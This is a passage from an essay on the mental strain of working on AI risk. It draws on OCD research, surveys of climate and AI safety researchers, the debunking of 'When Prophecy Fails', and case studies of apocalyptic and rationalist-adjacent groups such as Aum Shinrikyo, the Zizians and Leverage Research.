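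Some of these signs are less useful in AI safety. Obsessions usually feel foreign to the person who has them, but a researcher who fears an AI catastrophe generally thinks her fear is justified and has colleagues who share it. Comparing her with her community won't help much if everyone in it works 70 hours a week. Neglect of the important work is probably a better sign, because she can recognise it without first deciding how large the danger is.

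### How checking makes doubt worse

The most influential psychological theory of OCD begins with thoughts that nearly everyone has. In *Understanding and treating obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Salkovskis, 1999), the clinical psychologist Paul Salkovskis cites research that found unwanted, intrusive thoughts in at least 90% of people, with content indistinguishable from that of obsessions. He argues that people with OCD differ from others in how they interpret these thoughts.

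Most people who have an unwanted thought such as "Did I leave the gas on?" dismiss it or check once. A person prone to OCD takes the thought as a sign that she may be responsible for causing harm or failing to prevent it. Psychologists call this inflated responsibility, the belief that one has decisive power, and so a duty, to prevent a harm. This belief makes her anxious, so she checks the stove or asks someone for reassurance. The relief she feels makes her more likely to check next time. But checking also keeps the subject on her mind, and she never finds out whether something terrible would have happened if she hadn't checked. The thought soon returns and seems more important than before.

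In a 1976 experiment, Rachman, de Silva and Roper put 12 people with checking compulsions in situations that gave them the urge to check. Their anxiety fell immediately when they checked, and by a similar amount within an hour when the researchers asked them not to. The relief from checking is misleading because someone who always checks never finds out that the fear would have faded anyway.

Checking can also make people less certain. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes an experiment by van den Hout and Kindt, since replicated several times, in which repeated checking lowered people's confidence in their memory but not its accuracy. *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* found the same effect in people who repeatedly checked parts of their own bodies. They became less sure which part they had checked last, although they remembered it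 just as well.

The theory as a whole has less direct evidence. *Modelling OCD* (Mitchell, Hanna and Dyer, 2019) tested several parts of it on 170 undergraduates, and those parts fitted the students' answers well. Students with stronger beliefs about responsibility tended to have lower moods and to do more to neutralise their thoughts, and how they interpreted those thoughts accounted for the connection. But a good statistical fit doesn't establish what causes what, and most undergraduates don't have OCD. Among people who do, *Obsessional Cognitive Styles In Scrupulosity And Contamination OCD* found that those with scrupulosity had stronger beliefs about responsibility than those with contamination fears, though their OCD was no more severe.

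### The researcher who can't stop reading the news

A researcher lying in bed might wonder whether a company has released a dangerous model since dinner. She thinks that if she misses the news, she will have failed people she could have helped. She opens X, finds nothing alarming and relaxes. Ten minutes later she wonders whether she looked in the right places. If she does find a worrying post, she has to know what better-informed people think of it, and that takes another hour.

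Spencer Greenberg, who founded the psychology website ClearerThinking.org, explained this kind of vigilance in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems. He described a friend who is terrified of flying. The friend flies regularly but constantly checks the weather and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe if he keeps checking and the weather is perfect. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, people who check alarming news are only reminded of a danger they already knew about.

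Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, pointed out that existential risks, unlike flying, really are dangerous, but said that following every update doesn't make anyone safer. Getting through another week safely also won't much reassure a researcher who expects a catastrophe within three years. A person who fears that she left the gas on can see in the morning that the house is still there, but Salkovskis notes that obsessional fears often concern the far future, such as burning in hell, so nothing can disprove them in the meantime.

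She does need some news to do her job. Suppose one item a month should change what she does, and she checks the news 40 times a day, or about 1,200 times for each useful item. If she checked once a day, she would learn of that item about 12 hours later on average, which hardly matters to a project that takes months. A calm person with the same evidence and values would check once a day, so the other 39 checks are a distortion. The numbers would be different for someone who responds to security incidents.

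Overwork can serve the same purpose as checking. An extra hour at her desk relieves the researcher's guilt for the evening, but there is practically unlimited useful work left to do, so the guilt returns the next day. One person Greenberg surveyed wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". Similarly, Salkovskis writes that people with OCD sometimes adopt impossible standards for when a task is finished.

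### Distress among climate scientists

Climate scientists have spent decades studying a danger that frightens many of them. In a short 2018 article in *Nature Climate Change*, the psychologist Susan Clayton reviewed reasons to think that this work puts their mental health at risk, and what might make them more resilient. She did not measure how many were unwell.

In 2021 the journal *Nature* contacted 233 IPCC authors, and 92 replied. About 61% of respondents said that concern about climate change caused them anxiety, grief or other distress. In 2024 the *Guardian* contacted 843 IPCC lead authors and review editors, and 380 replied. More than three quarters expected at least 2.5°C of warming, only 6% thought the world would keep to its 1.5°C limit, and many described feeling hopeless, angry or afraid.

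People with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply, and neither survey had a comparison group, such as geologists. But the Guardian did ask about one important decision, and 17 of the 97 women who replied said they had chosen to have fewer children or none because of environmental crises. Fear may have distorted some of those decisions, but some of the women might have chosen the same when calm, since they knew more than almost anyone about the world their children would live in.

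The Guardian's survey also drew objections from some critics, who thought that scientists who talked openly about despair would damage their credibility. Three climate researchers, Lisa Schipper, Shobha Maharaj and Gretta Pecl, replied later that year that scientists can have emotional responses to climate change and still do objective work. The IPCC has sometimes projected too little change, which gives them some support, but its reports go through many rounds of review that could correct individual authors' distortions. To find out whether distress affects the work, someone would have to compare distressed scientists' conclusions with those of calmer colleagues who had the same data.

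### Distress among people who work on AI risk

Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on AI and other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

Very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, but most found the work psychologically difficult. Given a list of problems, the median respondent chose six. The most common were difficulty switching off from work (68%), imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%). About 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, and 52% said their difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness.

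The sample was not random, and the direction of the bias is unclear. Even a random sample of 80 people would give the 52% figure a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. People who are struggling may be keener to fill in a survey about psychological difficulties, but those who struggled most may already have left the field. People also tend to report more problems when they choose from a list than when they have to think of them.

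The survey is still good evidence that chronic strain is common in this group. Therapists who treat people working on existential risk similarly told Rodriguez that they see a constant, low-level state of emergency, and later a cycle in which people work frantically, neglect themselves and crash.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported similar problems at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most advanced models. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times summarised the report in an article titled "Are we making a monster?" (이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*). Several employees had taken leave or sought counselling for mental health difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intense testing before each new model's release and to how fast AI was improving and spreading. Any organisation of this size will have some employees who need mental health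 leave in a given year, so the report can't show that the institute's rate is unusual.

### Dread or ordinary job stress?

The sources who spoke to the Financial Times blamed both the workload and the technology, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In an online discussion of Greenberg's survey, zsolt kelly bene argued that ordinary job conditions might explain much of the distress. People who work on AI risk have an incentive to overlook this, because distress about the fate of the world is more flattering than distress about long hours and competition for status. The argument relied on a comparison with early-career academics, using *Nature*'s surveys of PhD students and postdocs and several smaller studies.

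| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% find it difficult | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students often have imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% report anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students have clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29% report hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students have clinically significant symptoms |
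| Loneliness | 32% report loneliness or isolation | 24% of doctoral researchers around Berlin were severely lonely during COVID-19 |
| Leaving | 45% have considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs have considered leaving over work-related mental health |

Hardly any rows in the table measure the same thing, so it isn't good evidence that the two groups are about equally distressed. It takes much less distress to tick "anxiety or worry" on a list than to reach a clinical threshold. Greenberg's team found very few cases of the clinical disorders they looked for, so his respondents may be healthier than PhD students.

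Another participant in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Academia is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, something else must be affecting them, and the prospect of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

Kelly bene replied that many people in AI safety do have insecure jobs. A 2025 estimate put the number of full-time jobs at organisations dedicated to AI safety at about 1,100, probably an undercount, while training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had also done another. MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, followed up 18 people five months after they finished an extended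 fellowship and found that about three were unemployed. These figures seem to answer the claim that AI safety lacks academia's pressures, but they don't show that those pressures cause most of the distress.

The details of Greenberg's survey slightly favour job conditions as the cause. Lawyers and junior doctors would recognise the most common complaints, while fear of death, the complaint most specific to catastrophe, is the least common of those listed above. But a belief in catastrophe could also cause the ordinary complaints. For example, a person might find it hard to stop thinking about work because she thinks the world is at stake.

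A better comparison would be within the field. If dread is the main cause of distress, researchers who expect a catastrophe soon should be more distressed than colleagues in similar jobs who expect it later or not at all. If the cause is job insecurity, people on three-month fellowships should be more distressed than permanent employees with the same beliefs. The headline figures combine respondents from all cause areas, so it would also help to look separately at those who work on animal welfare. Their work addresses enormous suffering but involves no approaching deadline for humanity. If they were just as distressed, short timelines would probably not be the main explanation.

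### Whether distress affects judgment

These surveys measured how people feel, how effective they think they are and whether they have thought of leaving, but not how good their judgment is. A researcher who gets less done because she is miserable may still choose the right project and interpret her results correctly.

The 52% who thought their effectiveness had suffered may also be poor judges of it. Someone with imposter syndrome underrates her own work almost by definition, and someone who feels guilty whenever she rests will probably conclude that she isn't achieving enough. Part of the reported loss could therefore be a symptom of the distress. But people whose judgment has got worse may not realise it, because they have to use that judgment to assess themselves.

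According to the 80,000 Hours summary of the interview, Greenberg also thinks that constant vigilance harms judgment as well as health. He supports the general point with an analogy to athletes, who would injure themselves if they trained at maximum intensity every day. Harm to judgment is plausible, particularly in people who sleep badly, but the survey did not test for it. The laboratory experiments on stress and risk-taking lasted only minutes, so they provide little evidence about the effects of constant vigilance.

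Research on OCD suggests a more specific way guilt could distort estimates. *Cognitive Beliefs Across the Symptom Dimensions of Pediatric Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes people who believe they have a duty to prevent a feared outcome and who also tend to overestimate how likely it is. If the same happened to an AI researcher, guilt could raise her P(doom), and a higher P(doom) would give her more to feel guilty about. But a high estimate could also be what causes the sense of responsibility. Someone who has good reason to think a disaster is likely, and who has relevant skills, ought to feel more responsible for preventing it.

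Experiments on checking suggest a different kind of harm, because people who check repeatedly become less confident without becoming less accurate. A scrupulous researcher might therefore delay publishing a sound result, or defer to a more confident colleague who knows less. *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior* reports a small experiment suggesting that mildly obsessive people may even be good at deciding when to check. Checking made participants' performance worse, but those who reported more obsessive symptoms were better at matching their checking to the difficulty of the task. Both results surprised the researchers, who asked for replications.

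Some survey respondents said they became less anxious once they started concrete work on the problem. Greenberg and Rodriguez attribute this to having some control. According to Salkovskis's theory, work could also act like a compulsion, bringing relief that soon wears off. Someone who feels better because she has some control should still feel better after a month and be able to take a weekend off, but someone who works compulsively should become anxious again whenever she stops.

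Researchers could fairly easily test whether distress affects judgment. They could ask 200 people in the field to rate their distress every month and forecast whether certain events will happen within a few weeks, then compare each person's forecasts in bad months with their own forecasts in good months. This would avoid the problem that anxious people may have been more likely to choose the field. The study would measure only forecasting, but it would be more informative than another survey of how people feel.

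### Heroic responsibility

The AI safety community calls an extreme sense of duty "heroic responsibility". The term comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its hero believes he is still to blame if he tells a teacher about a problem and the teacher fails to solve it.

This is close to inflated responsibility, except that people adopt it on purpose as an ideal. It also has a sensible use, because a person who takes responsibility for the result will follow it up. An engineer who reports a dangerous flaw to her manager and never asks whether anyone fixed it has done too little, since in a large organisation everyone can easily assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

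When the stakes are human extinction, this kind of responsibility has no natural limit. Suppose 2,000 people working for ten years reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800 million lives in expectation, or 400,000 per worker. If each works 2,500 days in that time, each day's work saves an average of 160 lives. A researcher who accepts these figures could conclude that taking Saturday off kills 160 people.

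That conclusion would be a mistake even if every figure were right. The 160 is an average over all the days worked, and a sixth day of work in a week usually adds less than each of the other five. If rest improves her work the following week, taking the day off could save lives. The calculation also doesn't show whether she is to blame. It gives her a reason to choose whichever way of working achieves most over ten years, and feeling terrible helps only if it makes her choose better or work more effectively.

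Holly Elmore of PauseAI US objects to heroic responsibility more bluntly. She thinks it is delusional to believe that there must be some way to solve the problem alone, because preventing a catastrophe will take small contributions from many people. They might not all contribute, and everyone could then die without it being any one person's fault. She recognises the impulse in herself. Refusing to live a normal life has made her feel as if she were "psychically fighting the threat", though it has no effect on AI.

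Elmore also claims that constant urgency leads to worse choices, and hers is one of the few accounts that deal with judgment directly. She says that people who come to PauseAI US often get frustrated with protests because they start small and need a lot of cooperation. These people would rather hope that a post or video will go viral and change minds within days, although she thinks this usually achieves little. Some repeat that they have only three years left, after which they will either have succeeded or be dead, and she worries that the most exhausted begin to see an advantage in dying.

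Elmore's observations come from running an organisation whose strategy depends on patience, so she has a stake in the argument. An impatient volunteer might have good reasons to think a three- to six-year plan will finish too late. When a reader asked whether nobody should work on scenarios with the shortest timelines, she questioned whether people who said they were doing so were really working or just panicking. She added that if nothing productive could succeed within three years, people should work on things that take longer. That would be good advice if the condition held, but some useful work can be done quickly, such as protecting training algorithms from theft.

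A more general defence of guilt is that it gets people to do the work at all. One person in the discussion of Greenberg's survey argued that people change careers and work hard because they are convinced that the stakes are enormous and too few people are helping, and that the same conviction makes them anxious. If so, making people less anxious by persuading them that their work matters less could do more harm than good. Greenberg concedes that harsh self-criticism often produces results, but he thinks it does a lot of psychological harm and may fail in the long run.

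But people also join for other reasons. Rodriguez remembers feeling something like a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she had learned something important and could help. Still, she doubts she would work as much without fear and guilt. When Greenberg asked her to imagine a dial that controlled her fear, she said she would turn it most of the way down, but not to zero.

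Rodriguez also realised that she wanted people to admire her for working hard, although she had told herself that her only motive was to do good. Greenberg thinks that people in such communities can compete over who pushes themselves hardest, even past the point where others admire it. Elmore finds that when people give up the constant sense of emergency, their allies try to pull them back into it, because the allies mistake urgency for seriousness. A person in that position may know that she would do better work if she rested, but keep going because she fears what her friends will think.

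## Apocalyptic movements and closed groups

Apocalyptic movements are extreme examples of how a group can affect its members' judgment. Allies who pull a tired colleague back into a state of emergency are a mild example. Critics often compare the AI safety community to apocalyptic movements, and some of what scholars have learned about these movements applies to people who fear AI, but the most famous study of one is unreliable.

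### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a suburb of Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 they told her that a great flood would devastate North America on December 21, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Laughead lost his job shortly before the date because he kept trying to convert people.

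Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group and later described it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). They and several paid observers posed as believers. The members practised a password, removed the metal from their clothes and waited, but no saucer came. Early on December 21 Martin received a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had previously done little recruiting now contacted the newspapers themselves and tried to spread their beliefs.

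The psychologists explained this with Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Holding conflicting beliefs is uncomfortable, so people try to reduce the conflict. A man who has given up his career for a prophecy can't easily stop believing it, but he also can't deny that the flood didn't come. He can reinterpret the prophecy and recruit others, because the reinterpretation will seem more credible if more people accept it.

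The theory predicts that believers will become more confident after a prophecy fails only under five conditions. They must believe the prophecy strongly enough to act on it, and must have acted on it in a way that is hard to undo. The prophecy must be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believers must recognise that this has happened. They must also have other believers around them, since the psychologists expected an isolated believer to give up the belief. Someone who has left a career or put off having children because of short timelines meets at least the first two conditions. If the theory is right, she might become more confident when her forecast fails.

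### What the researchers' notes show

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) argues that the book's main claims are false, drawing on Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines from the 1950s. Martin's group was recruiting long before the flood was due. In April 1954 she already believed that extraterrestrials were telling her to spread the news. In September a magazine printed Laughead's announcement of the prophecy, although the book says that apparently none of the recipients published it. The researchers' own notes describe members working hard to convert five visiting boys before the predicted date and telling them that only 144,000 people would be saved.

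The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book presents this as part of a period with little recruiting. On December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier appointed time, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book uses this to show how hard the group was working to win converts.

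The researchers influenced the group too. They and their paid observers made up about a third of its members, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. Members believed that Riecken had a special spiritual status, and he encouraged this belief. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he couldn't afford to doubt: "I've cut every bridge. I've turned my back on the world." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone, after which Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Riecken, one of the theory's inventors, had therefore helped produce its most dramatic evidence.

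The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later gained new followers under another name. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which neither defend the prophecy nor mention the message that replaced it.

Kelly's evidence about recruiting is strong, because much of it comes from notes the researchers made at the time. His claim that belief in the prophecy collapsed needs more qualification. Martin's remark could be a retraction or a reinterpretation. Laughead said in the same article that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". In May 1955 the Laugheads waited for another saucer, on the word of a different medium. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that the couple and Martin became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies that only belief in the specific prophecy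 counts. The Laugheads and Martin seem to have given up the date but kept the world view behind it.

Keeping a belief after a failed prediction isn't always irrational. A forecaster who wrongly expected superintelligence by 2027 might still be right that it would be dangerous, but she should become less confident in the reasoning that led her to that date. A group that never lowers its confidence in anything after a failed prediction is reasoning badly.

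Martin's message about the cancelled flood is a version of a claim that sensible people also make, that a disaster didn't happen because they worked to prevent it. Governments that restricted ozone-destroying chemicals can make this claim about the ozone layer, because scientists measured both the chemicals and the ozone. If 2030 passes without an AI catastrophe, safety researchers may want to make it too, but they would need comparable evidence, such as a dangerous behaviour that appeared in tests and disappeared when developers applied a particular technique.

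### What usually happens after a failed prophecy

Later researchers mostly did not find the surge in recruiting that Festinger and his colleagues described. A Baha'i group that wrongly predicted an apocalypse lost members and enthusiasm, and studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt their recruiting. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that a failed prophecy most often ends the group. Scholars had concluded otherwise partly because of survivorship bias, since sociologists are drawn to sects that last for decades and can find few members to interview from those that dissolve within a month. Of five groups that an influential review had listed as survivors, two fell apart immediately and one lost many of its members.

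Kelly argues that groups that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible do better than those that rely on a leader's private revelations. This makes sense, because followers can blame a misreading of the Bible and keep trusting the Bible itself. But some groups built around a living prophet survive too. About 600 members of the Church Universal and Triumphant moved to land near Yellowstone and built an underground town to prepare for a nuclear strike. When no attack came in March 1990, their leader, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, called it a "surprise practice run". Moreland (2014) reports in *Harold Camping and May 21, 2011* that she credited the members' prayers after another date passed uneventfully, and that about a third of the members left.

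Moreland also studied Camping's radio call-in programme, whose listeners included believers like those who turned down $500 in the Family Radio experiment. After his predicted date passed, Camping avoided questions, stressed the limits of his knowledge and blamed others for having trusted him. By contrast, the AI forecasters who wrote *AI 2027* responded to their early misses by publishing a review that scored their predictions.

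The broader theory of dissonance doesn't depend on Martin's group. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend it in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column on the site QOSHE, and point to thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians who believed an article saying that Jesus was not the son of God became more convinced of his divinity. The theory predicts this reaction, but the experimenter couldn't randomly assign who believed the article, so those participants may already have differed from the others.

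A much larger test had mixed results. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, describe an experiment in which 39 laboratories recruited 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that these people will move towards the position they defended, particularly if they feel they chose to write the essay. Their opinions did move, but instructions meant to give some of them more choice made no difference. The Harmon-Joneses object that even the participants with less choice felt fairly free. People do seem to adjust their opinions to fit what they have done, though researchers still dispute why.

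A LessWrong commenter discussing *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* suggested that Festinger and his colleagues may fit their own theory better than Martin does. If Kelly is right, their prediction failed and they responded by promoting it more widely.

### Belief in the end of the world is common

Most people who expect the world to end soon live ordinary lives. In a Pew Research Center survey, 10% of American adults said that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. That is more than 25 million people, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone because of this belief. Someone who expects God to end the world at a time God chooses has little to do except prepare and tell others.

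Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the US and Canada to study how apocalyptic beliefs differ. Nearly a third of their main sample of 1,409 Americans thought the world would end within their lifetime, according to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. Billet's team also measured whether people thought humans would cause the end, whether they thought a god would, how much control they felt they had over it, and whether they feared or welcomed it.

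Particle.news' *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw global threats as more serious and were more willing to support sweeping action against them. Fear of AI usually involves both beliefs. But this result doesn't show distorted judgment, because a calm person who thought humans were about to destroy the world would also want them to stop. The survey also measured support for action, and few people who support drastic policies take drastic action themselves.

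Billet told DW that people who believe both that they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow can tolerate threats that distress others. If this applies to AI, a developer who expects it to bring abundance might feel calmer than a critic who puts the same probability on disaster. The developer's calm would then be poor evidence that the danger is small. But Billet's surveys covered the general public, and nobody appears to have asked AI developers the same questions.

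### The few that become violent

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on trains in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Their leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted a final war that only his followers would survive. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed ten former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), argued that Asahara had moved from predicting the end to trying to bring it about.

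Lifton described several things that made this possible. Members treated Asahara's wishes as beyond question, and those who lived in the group's communes had cut themselves off from their families. Asahara told members that enemies were attacking them with poison gas, and he taught that killing a person could be a kindness because it saved the victim from accumulating bad karma and allowed a better rebirth. Aum had also recruited trained scientists who could make the weapons. But only a small inner circle knew about the sarin plot. Thousands of other members shared much of the group's belief about the end of the world and hurt nobody.

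Outsiders' actions can also lead to violence. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, distinguishes three kinds of group in *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000). Assaulted groups, such as the Branch Davidians, who fought federal agents near Waco, Texas, in 1993, become involved in violence because outsiders attack them. Fragile groups turn to violence when internal problems and outside opposition threaten the goal they care about most. She puts Aum mainly in this category because Asahara's prophecies and authority were under threat and the police were closing in. Revolutionary movements believe they must overthrow the present order by force to bring about a better one. A group can belong to more than one category and can move between them.

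Four features recur in these accounts: isolation from outsiders, a leader whom members can't question, a feeling of persecution, and a belief that members must themselves bring about or avert the end. But scholars identified them largely by studying groups that had already become violent, and peaceful groups can have them too. The Church Universal and Triumphant, for example, had a prophet who predicted war, a remote settlement and a purpose-built shelter, but its failed prophecies led to resignations rather than violence.

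Suppose, as a made-up example, that one apocalyptic group in 1,000 becomes violent, and that 80% of violent groups have all four features, compared with 2% of peaceful ones. Among 1,000 groups, about 20 peaceful ones and 0.8 violent ones would have all four on average. A group with all four features would have about a 4% chance of becoming violent, nearly 40 times the average, but 96% of such groups would be peaceful. The features are a good reason to worry about a group, but they don't justify treating its members as criminals, particularly since hostile treatment could add to their feeling of persecution.

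### Three groups near AI safety

The rationalist community grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays about how to think more clearly, and it overlaps heavily with the AI safety field. Ozy Brennan writes in the 2025 essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that the community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups. Belonging to the community gave Brennan unusual access, but it also meant writing about friends and former partners.

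The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists who want to use technology to transcend human limits. They are named after Ziz, Jack LaSota's blogging pseudonym. Investigators and journalists have linked them to six deaths. In November 2022 members allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword in California, and Lind shot one of them dead. Weeks later the parents of another associate were killed in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 Lind was stabbed to death before he could testify about the 2022 attack. Three days later a US Border Patrol agent and an associate of the group died in a gunfight in Vermont.

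Some of the cases are still before the courts. Teresa Youngblut could face the death penalty over the agent's killing. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reports that in July 2026 her lawyer complained that prosecutors had shared only limited evidence in 18 months. At that point the court had not set a hearing on his request that they preserve evidence. Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reports that LaSota will defend herself against federal gun charges. A verdict on those charges would not settle whether she had any part in the killings.

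Many academics who study abusive groups consider members' beliefs less important than threats, lack of sleep and isolation. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed, and Brennan thinks the Zizians were violent because of what they believed. They held an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, by which they should always escalate when threatened, and they had argued for it for years before anyone was hurt. Maximilian Snyder, who is accused of murdering Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so it is hard to see how she could have controlled him through isolation or abuse.

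But a rule about responding to threats is different from a belief that AI will kill everyone. The people who died included a landlord, a couple in Pennsylvania and a border agent, none of whom was building AI. Fear of AI seems to have contributed mainly by making everything feel important. One interviewee said the story about AI gave every action "great meaning", so that small and large matters seemed equally important. In this state of mind, an argument about the dishes would seem as important as a gunfight with the police. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview.

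Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, is a better test because conditions varied inside it. Its staff developed a theory of how beliefs and goals fit together in the mind, and used it on one another in "debugging" sessions that could last for hours. Some came to believe that harmful mental processes could pass between people. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Eventually factions fought one another with occult rituals.

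Other teams at Leverage remained fairly normal, especially those with practical goals outside the group, such as launching a cryptocurrency. If people on both kinds of team believed in saving the world, that belief can't easily explain the difference. The worst teams' daily activities seem a better explanation, though troubled people may also have been more likely to join those teams. Researchers at Leverage lived, worked and dated within the organisation and often relied on it for therapy. Each team also kept its research secret from the others, so the healthier teams couldn't notice what was going wrong elsewhere.

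In the third group, a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, the damage came largely from its leader, Brent Dill, whom several people have accused of sexual abuse. One former member thought the camp would have been fine without him. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, he would ask several others what they thought and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to her. He persuaded some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he recovered from depression, and that almost any sacrifice for him was therefore worthwhile. His argument resembles those about preventing extinction, in which a huge benefit justifies any ordinary sacrifice, but it didn't depend on AI.

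| Group | Isolation | Unquestionable leader | Felt persecution | Members must bring about or avert the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Strong in its communes | Yes | Strong | Bring it about |
| Zizians | Strong | Unclear | Probably strong | Felt that the fate of all sentient life was at stake |
| Leverage Research | Strong for many staff | No single one | Suspicion between teams | Felt that they were saving the world |
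| Black Lotus | Partial | Largely | Taught distrust of outsiders | No |
| AI safety field as a whole | Weak, but varies | No | Mostly weak | Avert it |

Believing that the stakes are high can also help people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, a shared home for young rationalists. He would get out of bed by telling himself that the whole future depended on it. He told Brennan that nobody could keep that up forever, but he learned to program, became less depressed and now has an ordinary job. He was as vulnerable as many people who joined worse groups and believed in the cause just as sincerely, but the people around him used his commitment to get him to learn practical skills.

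Belief in AI doom still creates a risk of its own. Someone who thinks humanity has a few years left may find other work pointless, yet lack the skills to get a job in AI safety. Brennan thinks such people attach themselves to any project that seems likely to help, and that some spend years trying to repair their own minds so they can contribute. The belief probably makes them easier to recruit and harder to discourage. But the AI company employees who signed the July letter acted on their fears by asking the government for help. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Nobody can rule this out without a count of similar groups elsewhere.

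### Does resembling a cult make a belief false?

AI safety resembles a doomsday cult in some ways. Its members expect a disaster that most people don't, some change their whole lives because of it, and a few leading figures have great influence. Some critics argue from this resemblance that the field's predictions are false. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults. When a group has three or four of them, people start to call it "cult-y" and don't always distinguish it from a group that has them all.

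A community's resemblance to an apocalyptic movement is only weak evidence that the danger it fears is imaginary, because people would also behave in many of the same ways if the danger were real. They would warn others, change jobs and spend time with people who shared their concern. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI poses a serious danger of extinction at 10%. She thinks a worried community would have an 80% chance of resembling an apocalyptic movement if the danger were imaginary, and a 60% chance if it were real. After seeing the resemblance, she should lower her estimate to about 7.7%. To lower it much further, she would have to look at the arguments and evidence about AI.

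A better version of the argument is that every past prediction of the world's imminent end has been wrong. But any survivor would find the same record, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The predictions also came from very different sources. Nobody else could check Martin's messages, while critics of AI doom can at least dispute what incidents like the Hugging Face break-in mean.

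History weakens one argument for believing in AI doom, namely that intelligent people sincerely believe in it and have made sacrifices for it. Laughead was a doctor, and he lost his career over a prophecy that failed. Sincerity can show that a warning isn't a marketing trick, but it is weak evidence that the warning is correct.

Most AI forecasts also differ from the prophecy in *When Prophecy Fails* because they give probabilities rather than a fixed date, so no single day can refute them. Believers avoid the crisis that Martin's followers faced, but they also lose the kind of occasion on which many of those followers left. A group that makes only probabilistic forecasts of distant events could go on being wrong for a long time, so it also needs short-term predictions that can be proved wrong.

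A group that is organized like an apocalyptic movement is more worrying than one that only shares such a movement's beliefs, even if the danger is real. Suppose that an AI company's staff live together, hear criticism only from people they have learned to dismiss, and can't challenge the chief executive. They could be right about superintelligence and still release an unsafe model, because nobody who noticed the problem could get the decision changed.

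Some isolation may be hard to avoid, such as the secrecy needed to protect training algorithms from theft. But the secrecy at Leverage also stopped colleagues from correcting one another. A company could restrict access to its algorithms and still let staff discuss safety concerns across teams, though it will sometimes be hard to discuss a concern without revealing protected details.

Outsiders who use the word "cult" loosely can further isolate a group's members. Brennan found that people from Leverage had to justify or apologise for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have helped them. Calling a frightened researcher a cultist could leave her with only friends who share her fear.

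## From extreme stakes to extreme actions

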